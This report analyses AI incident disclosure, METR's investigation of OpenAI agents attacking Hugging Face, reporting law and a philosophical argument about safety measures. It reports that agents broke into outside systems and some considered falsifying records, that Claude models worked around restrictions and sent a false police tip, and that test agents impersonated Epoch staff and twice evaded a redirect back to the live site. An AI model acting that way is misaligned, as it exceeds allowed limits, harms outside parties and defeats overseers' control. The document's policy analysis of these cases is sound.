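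After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three in which models had gained access to outside organisations' systems. It said a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic then reported a second set of incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most of these cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

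In one of those actions, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune reported that the tip was marked as spam, so it probably wasted little police time. Another false tip could send detectives after an innocent person. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the July incident "unacceptable".

| Case | Time before disclosure | Whom the company told |
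|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 10 days after the break-in | The public |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | A month after discovery | The Australian government |
| Three companies (Google) | Nearly two months | The public |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | 4 days after it halted its cyber tests | The organisations |
| Police website (Anthropic) | About two months after the tip | The police |

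These delays are measured from different starting points, so they can't be used to rank the companies. In Philadelphia, part of the delay came from Anthropic's failure to notice what its model had done, and better monitoring could shorten that part. In Australia, better monitoring would not have helped, because OpenAI already knew and chose to wait. A deadline that runs from discovery, like California's, would affect only the second kind of delay, and it could give companies an incentive to monitor less.

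Fischer and Presta found no federal law that clearly requires companies to report such incidents, and none of the cases so far has clearly met the threshold for reporting under state law. The companies therefore decided for themselves whom to tell and when. GovAI notes that the public learned of the incidents only from the companies, their victims, government evaluators and independent researchers.

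### Six days inside OpenAI

Cruise paid the law firm that investigated it after the crash. METR took no fee from OpenAI, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Two METR employees and the Redwood researcher, a METR contractor, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

The first visit, at the end of July, was meant to be the only one. OpenAI gave the team about 285 transcripts of agents' work, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. This sample could easily mislead because it would overrepresent agents that took part in the attack. METR noted such limitations in its drafts, and OpenAI invited the team back twice in August. On the last visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts covering the agents that had used the main message board, though the team already had some of them. METR then picked 100 messages at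 random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its data had written well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages.

This was unusually good access, and METR revised its report substantially after each return visit. But there were more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words long, which was too much for three people to read, so they relied on AI agents for most of the reading. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had attacked Hugging Face. METR caught them making errors and describing malicious behaviour too charitably. It did not catch them lying, but said it might not have noticed if they had.

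The terms of the investigation limited it more than its length did. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, all about the agents: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid anything, whether they collaborated and whether the test itself contributed. The agreement left out:

- earlier incidents during training, and the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems;
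- whether the agents had attacked other targets;
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how far the security breach went;
- how training had produced the behaviour;
- OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat.

METR could therefore establish in great detail what happened, but not when OpenAI's staff first noticed or why they did not stop the agents sooner. Arnold and Llerena had listed questions that outsiders needed answered. METR answered the ones about the agents' instructions and the type of models involved, but the ones about detection, earlier warnings and the security of the test environment were outside its scope. Those unanswered questions matter most to a court deciding whether OpenAI was careless.

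OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except a description of the investigation's scope and terms. It limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning and removed some details of how the internal model was trained and used. METR says the report notes any other removal that was important to its conclusions, a useful safeguard because readers can at least see where something is missing. OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone, and METR changed some passages in response.

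GovAI acknowledges that voluntary investigations like this one produced concrete lessons, but says their limited scope left important questions open. It also objects that nothing guarantees another investigation, since even the EU does not require an independent outside one. Arnold and Llerena add that a company that voluntarily shares information perversely attracts more scrutiny than one that stays quiet. Both criticisms are fair, but they concern the system more than METR's work. If OpenAI had refused to let anyone in, the public would have had to rely on OpenAI's own report of what the agents did.

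### Evaluators who stay

By November, both OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let outsiders work inside their companies for longer. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that six METR employees would have access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

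OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Evaluators who are already present when something goes wrong do not have to spend the first weeks negotiating access. They may also learn what normal behaviour looks like, which would help them spot warning signs like those in May. But an agreed scope could still exclude the most awkward subjects, as it did in August.

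Anthropic compared its arrangement to that of bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Those examiners work for a government agency, however, and a bank cannot send them away if it dislikes their findings. METR has no legal power to demand a document or halt a test, and its access depends on the companies' consent. In its August report, METR admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in had influenced some of its decisions about drafting and redactions, but it stood by its conclusions. METR now has staff inside both companies, so it would lose more access if they withdrew their consent.

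## Proposals for reporting and investigating AI failures

METR could study the Hugging Face break-in only because OpenAI gave it access, and no government could have ordered OpenAI to do so. Governments, researchers and AI companies have since proposed ways to make reporting and investigation more dependable. Many borrow from aviation, where pilots have reported their own mistakes confidentially since the 1970s and an independent board investigates crashes.

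### Choices in designing a reporting system

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares reporting systems in nine American industries, including nuclear power, rail and healthcare. Some help an industry learn from failures, while others help a regulator hold someone responsible. Few do both, because people are reluctant to report their own mistakes to a regulator that can fine them.

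The table compares aviation's confidential system, which exists for learning, with two legal duties for AI.

| | Aviation Safety Reporting System (US) | Article 73 of the EU's AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Pilots, air traffic controllers and other staff | Providers of high-risk systems | Developers of the most advanced models |
| What triggers a report | Anything unsafe, short of an accident | A serious incident | A critical safety incident |
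| How fast | No deadline, but legal protection requires a report within 10 days | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
| To whom | NASA, the space agency | A national authority | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Confidential? | Yes, NASA removes names | Authorities must protect trade secrets | Exempt from public records requests |
| What follows | Warnings about hazards | The provider must investigate and correct the fault | A public summary each year from 2027 |

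Both AI laws put the duty on the company that built the system, but that company may not be the first to hear of a problem. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a faulty product told the shop or service provider 81 per cent of the time, the manufacturer 26 per cent and a government agency 10 per cent. The deployer is the AI equivalent of the shop. More than 400 people attended a US government workshop on AI incidents in May 2026. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists dividing responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as work still to do.

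CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes combining mandatory reports from organisations with voluntary reports and a channel for the public, journalists and watchdogs. The Dutch benefits affair supports a public channel, because a nursery and a childminding agency saw the pattern years before the state admitted it.

Short deadlines produce thin reports, but long ones leave other people exposed. Wei and Heim suggest a quick first notice that the company can amend later. SAFE, a scheme that an AI industry alliance proposed after the Hugging Face break-in, has more stages. According to TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity*, a company would notify the affected organisation at once and file a confidential report within four business days. It would then publish preliminary findings within 30 days and an account of its repairs within 90.

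Choosing who receives failure reports also involves a trade-off. A regulator can order a fix, but it may not want to hear about failures that make its own supervision look poor, and people tend to be franker with an agency that cannot punish them.

### How a near-miss rule shortens the wait

Suppose a hospital AI system has a fault that makes it recommend a dangerous dose. A nurse or pharmacist nearly always catches the error, but one time in 200 nobody does, and a patient is seriously harmed. If the law requires a report only after serious harm, the fault will occur 200 times on average before anyone files the first report.

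The wait can easily be longer. The chance that the first 200 occurrences all pass without serious harm is

(199/200)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

and there is still a 5 per cent chance of no report after 600. If the system runs in 50 hospitals, each may see the error only a few times and put it down to bad luck.

If a rule also covers near misses, staff can report a failure the first time it occurs. They will not report every near miss, but even if they report only one in ten, the first near-miss report has a 95 per cent chance of arriving before the first serious harm. This is because each occurrence has a 9.95 per cent chance of producing such a report (0.995 × 0.1) and a 0.5 per cent chance of seriously harming a patient, and 9.95/10.45 is about 95 per cent.

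The disadvantage is that if staff reported everything, the authority would receive 200 reports for each seriously harmed patient. Real hospitals have a similar imbalance. In one study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 per cent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1 per cent caused major harm.

A near-miss reporting rule also depends on somebody noticing the near miss. Nurses notice a dangerous dose, but drivers do not notice a few extra cents on a litre of petrol, and nobody sees the polyp that a doctor overlooked. Regular measurement is more useful than incident reports for harms that people do not notice.

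Companies can exploit badly worded rules about when they must report a failure. Some American states exempted encrypted data from their rules on reporting data breaches, and companies stayed silent even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent, according to a 2023 study that Wei and Heim describe. The fall suggests that companies protect data better when they expect to have to report breaches.

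### What the public databases contain

Most public knowledge of AI incidents comes from the press. The AI Incident Database, which volunteers and researchers build mainly from news stories, held 1,597 incidents in late July 2026. Recent entries cover an Australian patient whose AI-written medical notes contained a false claim that she took illegal drugs, and a California police officer who misused a licence-plate reader system to track a woman. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, launched in 2023, searches the web for news reports and sorts them automatically.

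Such databases can show what kinds of harm occur but not how often, because they miss failures that reporters never hear about. News stories also rarely contain the technical detail an engineer would need to prevent a repeat.

Companies' reports to investors add very little. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) examined 307 incidents from the AI Incident Database involving 21 companies listed in the United States, and searched each company's main financial filings from the 12 months after each incident.

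| Strongest disclosure in the filings | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 |
| A related lawsuit or other legal consequence | 3 |
| General language about that type of risk | 278 |
| Nothing related | 22 |

Even the general language often didn't fit the incident, and it covered both the technology and the harm involved in only 84 of the 278 cases. Severity made little difference, as the filings substantively disclosed only two of the 42 most severe incidents. The few incidents that did appear had mostly cost the company a lot of money or led to formal legal action, such as the Cruise crash, for which General Motors reported an impact of about $478 million.

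These figures show that investor disclosure is no substitute for incident reporting. American companies must tell investors only what is likely to matter to them, and an injury to a stranger may not affect a large company's profits, so the figures do not show that anyone broke the law. Every incident in the sample had already reached the press, so the study cannot measure how many others never became public.

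Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, studied responses to AI incidents. They gathered 9,705 entries from three databases, including the OECD's, took one news article for each, and used a language model to classify the responses described in 6,893 of the articles. An existing list of ways to reduce AI risk did not cover many of these responses, so they added four categories: corrections and restrictions, legal action, financial measures, and avoidance or denial. Between 77 and 81 per cent of the classified entries, depending on the database, included at least one response in the new categories.

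That total combines companies that fixed a fault with companies that denied having one, so it is a poor measure of how well they behave. Reporters are also more likely to write about a lawsuit than a quiet repair, and an article that mentions a promised fix does not show that the company made it. But Popchanovska and colleagues make a good case for recording denials. A company that denies a fault delays information regulators and users need, and people remain exposed to the fault in the meantime.

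### Europe's Article 73

Article 73 of the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happen. Providers normally have 15 days from learning of the incident, but only ten if someone has died and two if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure (Loring, 2025). They can send an incomplete report first and add to it later.

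The European Commission (2025) issued draft guidance on the reporting duty that September, with a reporting template, and tried to follow the OECD's definitions. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance* says the final version was expected to apply from 2 August 2026, when the duty was due to start. But the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and welfare decisions and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The separate duty on providers of the most powerful general-purpose models already applies.

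Article 73, which has not yet taken effect, would probably have covered the Dutch tax authority's model, because the treatment of parents violated their fundamental rights. It would not cover petrol pricing. It also requires actual harm, so a provider would not have to report a dangerous dose that a nurse catches.

### Voluntary guidance in the United States

The United States has no equivalent federal law, but the government took more interest in October 2026 after Anthropic disclosed its second set of incidents. In one, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted 20 incomplete applications between May and August. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, recounts that the White House's AI task force then said developers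 must disclose such incidents immediately, and asked a senior defence official to design a disclosure process.

A week after Anthropic's disclosure, three federal agencies responsible for standards, intelligence and cybersecurity (NIST, NSA and CISA) published ten voluntary practices. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set. (The document says "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI.) The definition covers development, testing and ordinary use, and it applies even if nobody outside the company is affected. It excludes cases in which an attacker tricked the agent.

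Both the visa applications and the Hugging Face break-in easily fit this definition, though neither led to death or injury. The agencies also define a near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. But a control incident may be harmless, so many of the events they call incidents would count as near misses under a definition based on harm. Two companies could therefore publish very different numbers of near misses only because they use different definitions.

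Under the practices, companies would preserve evidence, stop the agents, check their containment before restarting, and notify the government, but no company has to follow them. Incident reporting is also voluntary in the UK. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of mandatory reporting among ten gaps in British AI safety policy and warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee disclosure.

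### GovAI's seven recommendations

In September 2026, GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, recommended seven changes to the reporting rules of the EU and US states. Much of the case for these changes comes from the events of 2026.

1. Make companies report near misses. California officials decided that the Hugging Face break-in fell below their threshold, even though hundreds of agents had attacked a real company. A rule that waits for deaths or huge losses will miss most of the warnings.
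2. Cover training, testing and internal use. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never for sale, and lawyers disagree about whether the EU's rules apply to it.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. OpenAI and METR agreed on METR's questions in advance, and these left out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.
4. Make it easier to trace an agent to whoever runs it. Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it, and the public waited five more days to learn that OpenAI was responsible. A victim who cannot identify the operator does not know whom to ask to stop the attack.
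5. Specify what data developers must keep. METR's findings depended on transcripts of the agents' work. Some of the agents had considered falsifying their records, so the logs need to be somewhere that agents cannot alter them.
6. Test safe harbours, which protect a company from some legal consequences if it reports early and candidly. Without them, the most informative report is also the most dangerous one to write.
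7. Make developers plan their repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons. Waymo recalled its cars to stop them passing school buses, and they kept doing it. Anthropic found break-ins in its own test records only after OpenAI's disclosure led it to look, which suggests that other companies might find some too.

Extending the rules to tests and internal use is probably the most urgent of these changes, because most of the known break-ins happened there. Legislators could do it by amending a definition. Independent investigation would be much harder to establish because it needs money, expert staff and legal powers. Tracing agents works best with companies that cooperate, because someone who runs a model on their own computer can remove any identifying label.

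GovAI's proposals are for developers of the most advanced models. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that reporting should extend beyond these models. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that freely available models could power a computer worm that spreads by itself and adapts to each machine it infects. The developer of such a model cannot see what it does on other people's computers, so any report would have to come from victims, deployers or security researchers.

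### What AI can borrow from aviation

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, has NASA run its confidential reporting system. NASA does not regulate airlines, and it removes names before reports enter the database. TinyFish's *What the evidence list actually defines* notes that the FAA waives fines for accidental violations if the person reports them within ten days, but that the protection excludes crimes, accidents, deliberate violations and repeat offenders. Wei and Heim report that the system has received more than two million reports and revealed hazards that no other source had shown.

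The aviation system is hard to copy. The Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates American railways, set up a similar system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. SAFE currently resembles the aviation system even less, because its reports would go to the industry alliance and it offers no legal protection.

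AI differs from aviation in ways that affect how well confidential reporting would work. AI companies compete fiercely and keep details of their models secret, and the industry has almost no labour unions, which help run some of the FAA's other programmes. AI also causes harm in many fields, from medicine to policing, so no single regulator has the relevant expertise.

Anonymity would also be weaker than in aviation. NASA can protect a pilot's identity by removing the name from a report, because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots. But a report about a test with tens of thousands of advanced agents could come from only a few companies, and anyone in the industry could guess which one wrote it. A confidential channel would therefore protect individual employees better than their employers. It would still be worth having, because employees at Cruise and OpenAI saw problems that their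 managers did not act on.

Independent investigation transfers more easily to AI. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but cannot fine anyone or write rules, so companies have less reason to treat it as an opponent. Wei and Heim add that it lets outside experts take part and is insulated from politics. The board also chooses which questions to investigate. American law keeps its conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, though claimants can use many of the facts its investigators collect.

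The board is already investigating Waymo's school bus violations, so part of this arrangement exists for AI on the road, but nothing similar exists for chatbots or AI agents. Investigators of those systems could run the same model in the same situation many times, whereas plane crash investigators cannot repeat the crash. They would need the exact version of the model, however, and OpenAI has already deactivated the internal model that attacked Hugging Face. A rule on preserving evidence should therefore cover the model as well as its logs.

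An AI accident board would also need others to report incidents before it could investigate them. Plane crashes are usually obvious, but an AI failure can go unnoticed even by the model's developer. Anthropic took about two months to discover that its model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

### Too many reports and too few staff

Too many minor reports could hide the important ones, so many people would keep the reporting of near misses voluntary. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, which large AI developers set up, says voluntary channels suit near misses better than formal reporting. The Future Society, a nonprofit, similarly proposes mandatory reports for the most serious events and voluntary ones for near misses, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via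 Federal Database Gains Support* (2025).

The number of reports would depend on what counts as reportable. If companies had to report every attempt by an agent to get around a restriction, a single test could produce thousands of reports. But Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs found only three break-ins, or about one in 47,000, and an authority could easily handle reports at that rate. Legislators could require companies to report near misses of that kind and leave other reporting voluntary. The railways' experience is a reason not to make all reporting voluntary.

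Even a modest number of reports needs people to read them, and the EU's 36-person evaluation unit also has to assess risks and prepare cases. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a proposal by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, includes government funding for handling reports. Legislators could also save effort by giving everyone who reports a failure a single point of contact. The US Coast Guard runs one for oil spills, railway accidents and several other emergencies, and passes each report to the responsible agency. AI could help sort reports, but given METR's trouble with its AI readers, people would still have to check the serious ones.

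### Legal exposure and trade secrets

In a candid report, a company discloses what failed, when it found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that this is the information a claimant or prosecutor needs. The company's lawyers may therefore advise it to write as little as possible. A mandatory reporting rule cannot easily prevent that, because a report can be vague without being false.

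Safe harbours are the usual way to encourage companies to report failures. IAPS proposed protecting companies from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. If this protection were too broad, victims could unfairly lose compensation because the company that harmed them had reported the incident. Aviation avoids most of this problem by excluding accidents from its protection.

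Even a safe harbour limited to near misses, which leave no victims to compensate, could affect later injury claims. Suppose a company reports a near miss in March and the same fault injures someone in June. The March report would be excellent evidence that the company knew of the danger. Companies will hesitate to file reports that courts can use against them, but without the report the injured person may be unable to prove negligence. A reasonable compromise is to exclude the report itself from evidence but let claimants obtain the underlying logs and emails, much as the law does with the NTSB's conclusions. GovAI's suggestion of a pilot makes sense because nobody knows how much protection AI companies would need before they became more candid.

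Safe harbours also do nothing about deliberate concealment. Cruise was legally required to describe its crash but left out the most important fact, so a reporting law needs to penalise false reports as well as protect honest ones.

It is harder to decide how secret incident reports should be. In California, they are closed to public records requests. They go to the governor and members of the legislature, but even in those copies, what companies call trade secrets may be redacted, as CalMatters (2025) reports. This secrecy may make companies franker with officials, but it prevents other developers from learning from the reports.

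Most of what other developers need to know is probably not a trade secret. To learn from the Hugging Face case, they need to know that agents found a way to message each other and then attacked an outside company. They don't need to know how OpenAI trained the agents. Describing a security hole, however, can help attackers until someone fixes it. The authority could withhold those details for a fixed period and publish the rest without the company's name, although some readers will guess it.

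### Rules in advance or a fast reaction

A broader dispute about when to regulate underlies these design questions. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma" much like Collingridge's, with the added worry that rules written too early may entrench bad policies. California's law is meant to ease the dilemma by making companies disclose more about risks, so that legislators can write better rules later.

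Some people would rely more on watching for failures and reacting to them. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, describes an October test in which the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs gave AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents probed the live website of the research group Epoch AI for answers and impersonated its staff. When Trajectory redirected them to a copy of the site, they twice found their way back to the real one. Both organisations published detailed accounts, though no law required them to, and Epoch proposed minimum standards for such tests.

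Neely thinks good regulation often begins this way. Insurers funded Lloyd's Register to inspect ships long before governments did, and from 1894 fire insurers funded Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical devices. Governments later wrote some of these practices into law. This history shows that useful standards can come from outside government, but the insurers learned largely from sunken ships and burned buildings, which they knew about because their customers filed claims. Epoch also happened to be a victim that could detect the intrusion and was willing to publish.

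Others want more protection before release. The British committee asks for evidence that a model is safe before it is released, and for powers to restrict or halt its deployment. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would treat the development of advanced AI as critical to national security, as governments treat nuclear power, and would legally require incident reporting after release. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the FRONTIER Act proposed in the US Congress would combine incident reporting with independent audits and emergency powers, and would override some state laws.

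Fast reaction works well when a harm appears quickly, people can undo it and someone has the power to stop it. The harm from OpenAI's flattering update appeared quickly and the company had the power to stop it, so it withdrew the update within days. A model whose weights anyone can download meets none of the three conditions reliably, because copies remain in use whatever its developer decides. The case for rules before release is much stronger for such models.

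A government that prefers to respond to AI failures after they happen still has to make some rules in advance. Investigators can't examine logs that a company has deleted, and nobody can quickly halt a system without the legal power to do so. Preserving evidence, reporting near misses and naming someone who can stop a system would be useful even if most other AI regulation turned out to be unnecessary.

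## The argument that safety measures make AI more dangerous

Three philosophers have argued that, under certain conditions, preventing AI failures makes people less safe, contrary to what plans to report and investigate such failures assume. They reason that if an AI system will eventually fail whatever anyone does, safety measures can only postpone the failure. By then the system may be far more powerful, so the failure may do far more harm.

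In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) present this argument as a puzzle. Each step looks reasonable but the conclusion is hard to believe, so anyone who rejects the conclusion should be able to say which step is wrong. *Philosophical Studies* published the paper in 2025.

### The doomed climber

Suppose a rock climber starts a climb that you are certain she cannot complete. Four feet up, she asks you for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher, but she would still fall. A fall from four feet might break a few bones, while a fall from much higher could kill her. It would therefore be better to refuse her the chalk, even though it is a safety device.

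The chalk does harm by working as intended. Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre, by contrast, injured a pedestrian because the car used it when moving was dangerous.

Cappelen and colleagues think AI development may resemble this climb, with the power of AI in place of height. Their argument has four premises:

1. Certain failure: we are sure that a safety failure will occur.
2. Getting worse: the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
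3. Comparison: we expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. Common decency: if you expect an action to make things worse, you shouldn't do it.

The argument's conclusion is that we should not provide the safety measures. A "failure" here means an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths, so neither the Cruise crash nor the Hugging Face break-in would count.

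The second and third premises are about expected outcomes, so luck can produce exceptions. If there are spikes and pillows on the ground, a high fall onto a pillow may do less damage than a low fall onto a spike. The argument still works as long as higher falls do more damage on average.

The history of chatbots gives the comparison premise some support. Sterri and Skjelbred note in *Automation and Its Discontents* that training AI on human feedback, a technique for aligning it with human values, was arguably crucial to making it useful and commercially successful. That success then pays for more powerful AI. This is the closest real example of chalk, although it does not show that the chalk will make the first large failure worse.

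The argument does not apply to every precaution. Cappelen and colleagues exempt sterilising surgical instruments, following aircraft maintenance checklists, locking your front door and labelling hospital medicines, none of which obviously makes a later failure more dangerous. They leave open whether nuclear safety measures are exempt. They also accept ordinary efforts to limit a known harm, such as developing an antiviral drug when an AI system is about to infect someone, unless those efforts speed up development of more powerful AI. A bias test for a welfare model would presumably be exempt too, because a fairer model is no more powerful.

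### Putting numbers on the climb

A simple calculation shows how the argument works and what it depends on. Let the power of AI be 1 in the first year, 2 in the second, and so on. Each year, if AI has not yet failed, it fails with probability *f*. The harm is the square of its power, so a failure in year 3 does 9 units of harm. The expected harm of the first failure is then

*f* × 1² + *f*(1 − *f*) × 2² + *f*(1 − *f*)² × 3² + … = (2 − *f*)/*f*².

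If *f* is 0.5, the expected harm is 1.5/0.25, or 6. A safety measure that halves *f* to 0.25 raises the expected harm to 1.75/0.0625, or 28. The harm rises because the first failure comes after four years on average instead of two, and in the bad cases it comes much later, when AI is very powerful.

This result assumes that AI keeps running until it fails. Suppose instead that people shut it down after three years.

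| | *f* = 0.5 | *f* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1: chance of first failure × harm | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 |
| Year 2 | 0.25 × 4 = 1.00 | 0.1875 × 4 = 0.75 |
| Year 3 | 0.125 × 9 = 1.13 | 0.1406 × 9 = 1.27 |
| Total expected harm | 2.63 | 2.27 |
| Chance that AI never fails | 12.5% | 42.2% |

The safety measure now reduces expected harm, because it makes AI much more likely to reach the shutdown without failing. But if the shutdown comes after four years instead of three, the safety measure raises expected harm slightly, from 3.63 to 3.95, and if it comes after ten years, from 5.9 to 16.3. So the argument can work even when failure is very likely rather than certain, unless the safety measure is strong. A measure that cut *f* from 0.5 to 0.01 would reduce expected harm over ten years from 5.9 to 3.6.

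The calculation also counts only the first failure. Suppose AI stays in use after a failure and can fail again in any later year. Over ten years the squares add up to 385, so the expected total harm is 385*f*, which is 192.5 when *f* is 0.5 and 96.25 when it is 0.25. Halving the chance of failure halves the total, even though it makes the first failure worse. Counting only the first failure makes sense if it kills everyone or leads people to give up AI for good, but a failure that killed 10,000 people might do neither.

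### Three replies and the philosophers' answers

Cappelen and colleagues group the possible replies as optimism, mitigation and holism.

Optimists reject the premise that failure is certain. They have to show that safety can improve faster than danger grows. Making disasters rarer is not enough, because a longer wait makes the first disaster worse. For example, if *f*, the yearly chance of failure, starts at 0.25 and halves every year, AI has about a 58 per cent chance of never failing, and the expected harm is about 2, compared with 6 when *f* stays at 0.5.

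The philosophers give three reasons to doubt that safety can improve so quickly. The first is "bottlenecking". Every safeguard relies at some point on fallible people, rules, code or switches, which limits its reliability. The second is a "perfection barrier". Hitting a bullseye that covers a tenth of a dartboard can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the board. Improving safety similarly requires ever finer precision, whereas a powerful system can do damage at random. The third is "equilibrium fluctuation". AI could help to make AI safe, but even if its power to protect kept pace with its power to harm, the balance between them would fluctuate, and one brief lapse could be disastrous.

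These are good reasons to think that no safeguard will work perfectly forever. They are weaker reasons to expect a disaster before people stop or change course. Two of the three philosophers have also published a way of estimating the danger that leaves plenty of room for survival. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four things that could save humanity over the next few thousand years:

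- scientific barriers prevent anyone from building extremely powerful AI;
- humanity bans it;
- its goals give it no reason to destroy us;
- people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems.

Suppose humanity has four ways to avoid destruction, and each has a 50 per cent chance of working when those before it have failed. The chance of destruction is then 0.5⁴, or 6.25 per cent. If each has a 10 per cent chance of working, the figure is about 66 per cent, and if each has a 90 per cent chance, it is 0.01 per cent. These figures make it hard to treat the destruction of humanity as certain, though a smaller failure, such as one that kills 10,000 people, could still be certain.

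Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is an optimist in this sense. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) argues that the risk of disaster depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it, and is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) objects that Amodei asserts, without arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

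Mitigation means limiting the damage when a failure comes. It challenges the premise that a more powerful AI does more harm when it fails. The philosophers answer that mitigation faces the same three obstacles, and that some damage, such as lost lives, is irreversible. Mitigation may also make the timing of failures less predictable, which raises the average harm when harm rises steeply over time. In the calculation above, a failure in year 5 does 25 units of harm, but a failure that is equally likely in year 2 or year 8 does 34 on average.

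They concede that fixing handles to the rock face might be a great idea, because although the handles would help the climber get higher, she could also grab one to slow her fall. Many real safeguards probably resemble these handles. For instance, restricting what an AI agent can reach on the internet makes a break-in less likely and also limits the damage if one happens.

Holists object to judging a policy by the first failure alone. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first attack 15 times as deadly, because the town becomes the first target, but fewer people die overall. Other holists argue that we would learn more from a worse first failure, or that the benefits of AI outweigh even a catastrophe.

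Cappelen and colleagues reply that if safety measures make one climb worse, they make every climb worse, and that nobody can be confident about such large benefits and harms. They are more cautious about the terrorist example. They say nobody can be sure that an AI catastrophe is coming regardless. They also say safety measures might make one happen sooner by attracting investment, but they agree that the overall effect is complicated.

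They seem wrong to describe holism as an attack on the comparison premise, because a holist can agree that safety measures make AI more powerful at its first failure. The terrorist example instead undermines the getting-worse premise, according to which the first failure indicates how the whole world will fare.

### A pause escapes the argument

You can help a climber by giving her chalk or by persuading her to stop. A pause in AI development would likewise stop AI from becoming more powerful before its first failure, so the comparison premise would be false for a pause. Suppose developers freeze AI at its third-year power and keep using it. The expected harm of the first failure then falls from 28 to about 6.1 if *f* is 0.25, and from 6 to about 3.8 if *f* is 0.5.

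Cappelen and colleagues accept something close to this. They say their argument could lead to bans on some AI research, restrictions on hardware or less of certain kinds of safety work. They are therefore arguing against measures that help AI become more powerful, and someone who wants to limit its power can accept all their premises.

Safeguards and a pause can also work together, as they did in the example with a shutdown after three years.

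### Small accidents as warnings

Safety measures might also backfire by preventing smaller accidents that would have alarmed people. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne imagine that in 2030 an AI system could destroy a small city, but a safety technology stops it. Nobody is alarmed, so companies keep building more powerful systems. In 2040 one of these gets past the old technology and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed in 2030, governments might have banned further development.

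They contrast accident prevention with "accident leveraging", working to turn an accident into a ban on dangerous research. An accident is more likely to lead to a ban if it is large, if AI clearly caused it and if no simple fix would have prevented it, but larger accidents are less likely to happen. People who rely on leveraging may prefer making companies pay for harm afterwards to licensing models in advance, since licensing prevents more accidents. They should also blame the whole industry instead of a few bad companies.

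The historical evidence is mixed. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 injured nobody, and Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne write that nobody has built an American nuclear plant from scratch since. But orders for reactors had fallen sharply before the accident, and an existing plant in Georgia added two reactors in 2023 and 2024. Air pollution kills about seven million people a year and cars kill more than a million, yet we have banned neither cars nor the other main sources of pollution.

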